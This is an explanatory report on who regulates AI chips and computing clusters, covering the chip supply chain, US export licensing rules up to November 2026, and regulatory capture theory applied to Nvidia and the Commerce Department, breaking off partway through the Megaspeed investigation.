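# Who should regulate AI chips and computing clusters, and the risk of regulatory capture

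## Compute and the points where it can be controlled

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence, together with the hardware that supplies it. Since about 2022, governments have treated it as something to regulate in its own right. The United States licenses exports of the most powerful chips, the European Union places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and several governments are paying for computing centres of their own. Whoever makes these decisions has considerable influence over who can build and use advanced AI, so it matters who the regulator is and how great the risk is that it will end up serving the companies it oversees, or itself.

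### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations AI uses, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, many done at the same time. AI chips developed from the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for drawing images on a screen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers first trained AI systems on GPUs. The best-known AI chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. It is no longer new and brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), but analysts still use it as a unit and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

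A cluster is many AI chips linked so that they can work on one task, usually in a data centre. The most demanding task is a training run. The chips pass vast amounts of data through a model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Once the model is finished, the same kinds of chip run it for users. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but Sastry and colleagues point out that models produce so many answers that running them takes up most AI compute overall. Controlling chips therefore means controlling the use of AI as well as its creation.

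The compute used for notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter companion to the 2024 report.

### One chip, from design to a rented hour

An Nvidia chip that ends up in a data centre in Malaysia starts as a design in California. Nvidia doesn't manufacture the chip itself, but it decides what the chip can do and, later, which customers get it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI compute shipped by five leading designers, while Google accounted for roughly 22% and China's Huawei for 3%, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. In *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's market share at about 70% and expects that share to shrink as the big cloud companies design their own chips.

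Nvidia can stop the chip at this point by refusing a customer. The US government can stop other designers' chips soon afterwards. Since November 2026, factories have needed a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers headquartered in Israel cannot get "authorized" status, so those not already approved face immediate disruption.

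The design then goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI. Some sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, TSMC prints its circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest lines it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. ASML has built 340 and told American officials that it knows where every one of them is, The Economist reported in *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*

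Several parties could stop the chip from being made at this stage. TSMC can turn down the order, and the government of Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC. ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, can withhold new machines or stop servicing old ones. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. The two governments do not always agree on who should control ASML's exports. In November 2026 the Dutch rejected a US bill, the MATCH Act, that would give allies 150 days to match American limits on ASML's older machines or face unilateral enforcement, as IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

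The processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, happens about eight weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes TSMC's process, which places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC essentially controls the capacity for this packaging too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

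Packaging and memory get less attention than EUV machines but may be the better place to limit AI chips specifically. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. A cut in packaging would therefore affect almost nothing except AI, while a cut in wafers would also affect phones, because much of the remaining wafer supply goes to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm.

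Next, the chip needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export rules. It claims authority even over a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States, because the chip was made with US technology. Malaysia is one of five countries for which BIS began requiring licences in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an exception for chips going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS can block a sale by refusing the licence.

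In Malaysia the chip joins thousands of others in a data centre. The data centre needed building permits and a very large supply of electricity to open, and local authorities could have blocked it on either ground. From now on the owner of the building matters most, and here too there are few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, probably use less than half of AI compute, Epoch AI argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although their share may grow a lot within a few years.

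The last step is remote access, in which a customer rents time on a chip and sends it instructions over a network. The operator can end the session at any moment, if necessary by unplugging a cable. American authority now extends to this step too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes new duties on companies that hold the chips after export, including companies outside the United States. A data centre needs authorisation if it provides more than a set amount of compute to firms based in China and certain other countries.

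### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They compare it with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and none of these does well on all four counts.

Large computing clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to an estimate reported by The Decoder. A large data centre can cover several football fields. A satellite image can show the building, but not which models are inside or whether the chips are training a model or forecasting the weather. A regulator needs the operator's cooperation to learn that. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that someone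 could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

Excludability means that the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, and that two people cannot use the same processing power at once. By contrast, once a paper describing an algorithm is public, anyone can copy the algorithm for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

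Compute can also be measured, unlike the talent of a research team. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. It is harder to establish how much compute went into a particular model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

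The concentration of the supply chain strengthens the other three properties, but it is probably the least permanent of the four. China has assembled a prototype EUV machine, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce (2025). The machine generates the right light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. In July 2026 Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (2026) still described EUV tools as something China could neither make nor obtain. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has suggested that an ASML machine may have reached China, but he has made no evidence public, and ASML flatly denies it. If these dates are right, the supply chain will stay concentrated for some years. Ansari worries that the more ambitious technical controls,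 such as meters inside the chips, would take about as long to develop and spread.

Compute controls have a further limit, whatever the supply chain looks like, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and some powerful models never needed much. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Controlling compute works best on the largest models of the day and poorly against small models with a dangerous speciality.

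### Counting chips and counting operations

Two units appear throughout the law on compute. The first is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The second is total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use to measure how powerful a chip is. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits used to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's peak speed, as Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales*, so the chip's TPP stays roughly the same.

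An H100 performs about 988 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 988 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the threshold for the main US chip control, which is 4,800 according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

The November 2026 rule restricts remote access to computing power above 12 million TPP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs to the government once they reached 10^26 FLOP. To estimate how long 12 million TPP of hardware would need for a run of that size, we assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

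- Number of chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- Useful speed: 760 × 988 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second
- Time needed: 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over ten years

With 8-bit numbers the time falls to about five years, which is still far too long for a commercial developer. Finishing in 100 days at 16 bits would take around 29,000 H100s, or nearly forty times the 12 million limit.

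A limit on stocks of chips and a threshold on training runs apply to different activities. The 760 chips cannot train a model of the largest class in a useful time, but they can run a finished model for many customers, or train a 10^24 FLOP model in under six weeks. A 10^26 FLOP threshold covers neither use. An American lab that trains an enormous model in Texas on chips it already owns exports nothing, and a limit on what foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies would not affect it. The two limits also rely on different evidence, since an inspector can count chips in their racks, but the FLOP total of a training run is a number in the developer's own records.

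### The trouble with a short list

Compute is easier to regulate because its supply and ownership are concentrated in a few companies. An agency that wants to follow the supply of advanced chips can start with one maker of lithography machines, one dominant manufacturer, three memory companies and five large owners of data centres. But the agency's decisions matter a great deal to each of these companies, so each has a strong reason to spend money and effort on influencing it. Those who control permission to buy chips may also be tempted to exploit that power. A buyer who is refused an Nvidia chip has few alternatives, so the permission is valuable, and an official or a government can ask for something in return.

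Heim and colleagues warn that companies may try to capture the regulator and that officials may find new opportunities for corruption or for gathering power. They also disclose that several of the 2024 report's co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has a large stake in how governments regulate compute, and they call it healthy for readers to be suspicious for that reason.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A conflict of interest exists when a decision-maker stands to gain from one outcome of a decision meant to serve others. A body has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and police it. A remedy for one of these problems can do nothing for another. For example, strict lobbying rules might limit Nvidia's influence over BIS, but they wouldn't stop a government from holding up a chip licence to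 win a concession in a trade negotiation.

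## How the United States licenses AI chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides where most of the world's advanced AI chips may go. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the department list sensitive goods and require licences to move them. The act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

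ECRA also lets BIS act quickly. Most US agencies must publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, and companies can then challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA exempts BIS from the draft and comment requirement and from most of that court review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which reopened the Chinese market to some powerful chips, took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

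### Which chips need a licence

An exporter first has to classify the chip. Every controlled item has a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Exporters usually classify their own products but can ask BIS for a ruling. An AI chip's classification depends largely on its total processing performance.

BIS first exercises discretion when it sets the performance limits. Its January 2026 rule treats chips below 21,000 TPP more leniently. An article in the National Law Review (2026) puts AMD's MI325X at 20,919 and Nvidia's H200 at 15,832, while Nvidia's newer B200 comes to about 36,000. BIS appears to have chosen the limit with particular products in mind, since it is less than half a percent above the MI325X's figure and the rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

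Whether a classified chip needs a licence depends on its destination, buyer and use. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. An applicant can expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and almost certain denial under a "presumption of denial". "Case-by-case" review commits BIS to neither outcome, so it gives officials the most discretion.

### From application to licence

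The exporter applies online, naming the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the final user. Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in time counts as having no objection. If the departments agree, BIS issues or refuses the licence. If they don't, the dispute moves up through the following levels, and a department that loses at one level has five days to appeal to the next.

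| Level | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials of the four departments, with Commerce in the chair | The chair decides after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | Majority vote |
| President | The President | Alone |

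Commerce has the most power at the lowest level of review, where its official chairs the discussion and can approve a sale that the three other departments oppose. To contest the approval, those departments must persuade a senior official to spend time on an appeal to a higher level, where they can outvote Commerce.

The process should end within 90 days, but the time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count. In practice, officials can therefore delay a sale without refusing it or giving reasons. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes slower licensing from early 2025 to mid-2026, and points to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. An applicant can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate or due to a lack of staff.

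When BIS approves a licence, it can attach conditions, such as a limit on quantity, a list of permitted users or a duty to report. The law keeps most of this confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who applied, who got a licence and on what terms.

BIS can also visit the buyer after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be. It posts export control officers abroad to make these visits, but in China they can inspect only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Otherwise BIS relies on records, tips and companies that report themselves. It chooses which leads to follow and how large a penalty to seek.

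Penalties can be heavy, but they come late. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal shipments to China in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. That was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. More inspectors may shorten the delay. The bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year, and Miller Chevalier reports that the bureau has asked for a further $215 million, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

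### Who puts a company on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by chip. It names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations to list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, when appropriate, Treasury.

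Adding an organisation to the list takes a majority vote, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list, but none can formally veto a new listing. An outvoted department can appeal to the same higher bodies that settle licence disputes.

A case from 2026 suggests that the committee's chair matters more than the voting rule implies. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had said there was no evidence of such exports. State and Defense hold only two of the four regular votes, but if Treasury had been seated, the three departments would have had a majority of three out of five. Bessent explained the delay by saying that "Commerce has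 the pen", according to *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* in The Times of Israel. Curi and Caputo (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Scoop*, report that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, responded to warnings about the company by saying that the listing was the Commerce Secretary's decision. If that is right, the decision had passed from the committee to one person.

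The pace of listing has varied widely. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS added 143 organisations in 2025, the last 29 in October, and none in the first half of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next additions came on 23 November 2026, when Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies.

BIS can also change which companies a listing covers. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, so that a listed firm could no longer buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 2026. Miller Chevalier sees a wider shift in this period towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier governments used them mainly for national security.

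### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for chip exports with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the 18 first-tier countries would need no licence. Second-tier buyers could expect approval within national limits on the number of chips, and buyers in the third tier, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also controlled the export of some models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and aimed to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits.

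Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The formal repeal took another eighteen months, during which the rule remained in the regulations but its effect depended on an instruction from one under secretary.

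### H200s for China: the rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to applications to export chips as powerful as the H200 to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a 25% payment to the US government, and BIS changed its rules accordingly five weeks later. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the chips were already on sale in the United States.

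To qualify, the exporter must certify, among many other things, that the sale will not delay any order for use in the United States or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation meant for American users. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau are also capped at half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, so China can receive at most one H200 for every two shipped for American use. Because the count begins when the chip first went on sale, a chip that has sold in the United States for years starts with a large allowance.

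Other conditions concern the buyer. Military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List may not receive or rent the chips. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and must name any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to give models trained on the chips to users who weren't disclosed in the licence application.

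Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The testing must take place in the United States, and the laboratory may have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) stresses the policy's narrow scope. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

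Some of these conditions are harder to verify than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and catch a false description, but it can't find out who will use the chip a year later. For that, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. The conditions about supply are also hard to verify, since they require a judgement about what factories would otherwise have produced. BIS may check certifications by any method it chooses, and can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review, which can still end in refusal.

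### Rented chips: the rule of November 2026

The January rule left a large gap, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's article describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

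BIS released its answer on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It takes 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, to exceed that limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

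Suppose a data centre in Japan has 2,000 H200s and rents 500 of them, about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese firm. The operator doesn't need a licence. If it then rents another 300 to a second Chinese firm, the total reaches 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs authorisation from BIS, although no chip has moved. Splitting the customers between two sites makes no difference if the sites work as one system. An operator that was already over the limit when the rule took effect has 90 days to get a licence.

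Sellers now have to look into their customers' customers. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's records of its checks on clients, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. According to Holland & Knight, the duty extends to indirect service, such as when a data centre's client comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company.

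The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports it. Under the National Law Review's interpretation, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing from a data centre in Texas without the licence that would be required in Japan.

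The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies however the chips will be used, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. American-owned recipients are exempt if monthly reports are filed. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, the reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. Holland & Knight says exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licences as well, except those to approved parties. In July 2026 BIS had approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences, while noting the country's commitment to invest in American data centres.

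Officials gain a good deal of discretion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can notify an individual company in writing that it needs a licence for specified goods and destinations. It also decides applications case by case, so the 12 million limit determines only who has to apply.

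### Who wrote the November rule, and whether the law allows it

In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

ECRA gives these powers to Commerce, so BIS will interpret the rule, answer exporters' questions, process the licences and investigate breaches, even though it went out of its way to say it hadn't written the rule. Treasury has no regular role in reviewing licence applications. Influence over BIS alone was not enough to stop the rule, because other parts of the government could force it through, and this limits the risk of regulatory capture. But a company that dislikes the rule gets another chance to influence BIS with each licence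 application, because BIS leads the review.

There is also some doubt about whether ECRA allows the rule. The act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of calculations. For this reason, BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale points out that BIS went ahead with the rule even though it had seemed to believe it needed a new law.

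The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes the position that it regulates the hardware. Export law has long allowed it to require a licence for an item based on how the buyer will use it, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also permits other actions necessary to carry out the act. On this view, selling chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies is an export for a restricted use, and a later change of use counts as a transfer within the foreign country.

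The argument is fairly strong for a new sale, where a chip crosses a border and the seller knows what it is for. It is weaker for chips that arrived lawfully years ago and haven't changed hands, where the only new fact is the tenant's nationality. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

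BIS also claims that part of the restriction already existed under a rule of October 2023, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now interprets those words as having always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company rents more than half of its computing power, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had thought the rule did not cover such data centres, and BIS's earlier advice gave them some reason to think so. Officials can now choose whether to pursue companies for years of past business, which gives them leverage over those companies even if they never bring a case.

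### What the licences produced

The public knows what BIS approved only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to release the records on 19 November 2026. Over roughly five months to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

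If all of these were H200s, their combined power would be about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 1,100 times the amount of rented computing at a single data centre that triggers the November rule. The two policies don't conflict in law, because a Chinese company needs American permission in either case. But in the spring BIS was approving far more computing power for China itself than the threshold the November rule sets for renting.

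Tencent was to receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that its licensing follows the January rule, with its added security requirements. Being on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not in itself bar a company from receiving a chip licence, so the approvals may have been within the rules. That does not settle McGuire's question about the quality of the review.

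None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur (2026) found major orders marked "not shipped" in the records. Some deliveries followed, and on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China. The 879,000 figure is therefore a good measure of what BIS was willing to allow, but a very poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

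Licence records also omit every chip that reached China without a licence. Trade statistics can't fill that gap, because Malaysia's import figures are the same whether a chip is used by customers there, used remotely and lawfully by a tenant abroad, or shipped on to a prohibited buyer.

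## Regulatory capture and the case of Nvidia and the Commerce Department

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His argument still shapes how people think about agencies like BIS, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes it in a case against writing special laws for new technology. Many agencies don't fit Stigler's description, and researchers have since tried to distinguish captured agencies from those that merely listen to the companies they regulate. BIS is hard to classify because several of its decisions in 2025 and 2026 suited Nvidia very well, but the president also wanted some of them, and most of the officials who blame Nvidia have not given their names.

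### How a company can come to steer its regulator

Stigler's argument is about who has a reason to act. Suppose a rule would bring one company $10 billion and cost each of 340 million Americans $50, or $17 billion in all. The public would lose more than the company gained, but nobody would hire a lobbyist to save $50, and most people would never hear of the rule. The company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get it. The economist Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why large groups with small individual stakes rarely organise.

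Nvidia's sales to China are far larger than the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports. In the year to January 2025, those sales, including Hong Kong, came to about $17 billion, while BIS had a budget of about $191 million. Nvidia took in the equivalent of the agency's annual budget from Chinese customers roughly every four days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). That is more than 200 times BIS's annual budget, even with the extra $44 million it received for 2026. Sales are not profit, but BIS also has to spread its money over every other controlled product.

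Nvidia wants looser rules, whereas Stigler was thinking mostly of established companies that want strict rules because they keep competitors out. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive" capture for cases where industry weakens regulation. This kind is harder to prove, since the evidence is often something that didn't happen, such as a case that nobody pursued. The public also has better-organised defenders in the chip case than in most of Stigler's examples, because the Defense Department, the State Department and several committees of Congress care a great deal about where AI chips go.

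In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled how an agency can serve an industry by withholding information. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm's costs are either high or low, and at first only the firm knows which. The legislature has to set a price that would keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm earns an extra profit, R. The agency's job is to find out the firm's costs. Sometimes it obtains proof, which it can hide but cannot forge.

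If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts the price and the firm loses R, so the firm would spend up to R to keep the officials silent. It can't safely give them cash, so it has to use indirect favours, which are worth less to the officials than they cost the firm. If a favour that costs the firm $1 is worth only a fraction k of that to the officials, silence is worth at most k × R to them. With R at $10 million and k at 0.2, the legislature has to make honest reporting worth at least $2 million to the officials. Alternatively, it can reduce R by writing rules that leave the firm less to gain from secrecy.

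If BIS were captured, it might hide where exported chips ended up. If it learned that chips had been diverted and dropped the matter, there would be no decision for anyone to challenge. But its silence would help the chipmaker much less if another agency could find out the same thing.

Officials can also come to favour an industry without any bargain. An agency that needs to know how a chip performs, or who is buying it, often has to ask the manufacturer, which decides what to tell it. Staff also move between agencies and the companies they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may regulate it leniently, though another might try to impress future employers by being tough. In what researchers call cultural capture, officials adopt the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, move in the same circles or admire them.

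### A test for capture

Most regulation involves some contact with industry, and some of that contact is useful, so *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Carpenter and David Moss, sets a test for anyone who alleges capture. They must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused this shift through actions effective enough to explain a good part of it. Under this test, an agency is not captured if it makes an honest mistake or agrees with a company for its own reasons.

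They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without any regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation is compromised but still worth having. BIS's critics want more chip controls, so they are alleging weak capture.

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI, though not much to chips. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These are the channels of influence they mentioned most often, with donations for comparison:

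| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and steer research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' admiration | 7 |
| Media capture | Shape press coverage | 7 |
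| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three mentioned the use of rules against competitors. These concerns fit corrosive capture better than the kind Stigler described. The counts show which channels of influence experts notice, but not how much any channel changes policy. Enforcement is the main issue at BIS, but the experts hardly mentioned it because in early 2024 there was almost no law on general-purpose AI to enforce.

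Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead looked for capture in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, and two people marked which ones each of 100 articles described. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The two readers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common justification for industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

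The two readers at first agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35, and settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group of articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. The list includes hype about technology and breaches of copyright law, which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture without evidence that they had changed policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they are not measuring how much capture occurs.

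Neither study can settle whether Nvidia captured BIS. For that, each decision has to go through the three questions separately.

### Megaspeed: an investigation and a phone call

Megaspeed is the best documented of the disputed cases. In October 2023 Commerce stopped sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly created company in Singapore, and Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) sets out this history from reporting by the New York Times. Alibaba then committed to being Megaspeed's main customer, and lenders and investors supplied billions. Megaspeed eventually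 bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

None of this proves smuggling. Megaspeed was nominally a Singaporean company, and sellers could supply it without a licence. But the timing justified close scrutiny, and Commerce investigated. The investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

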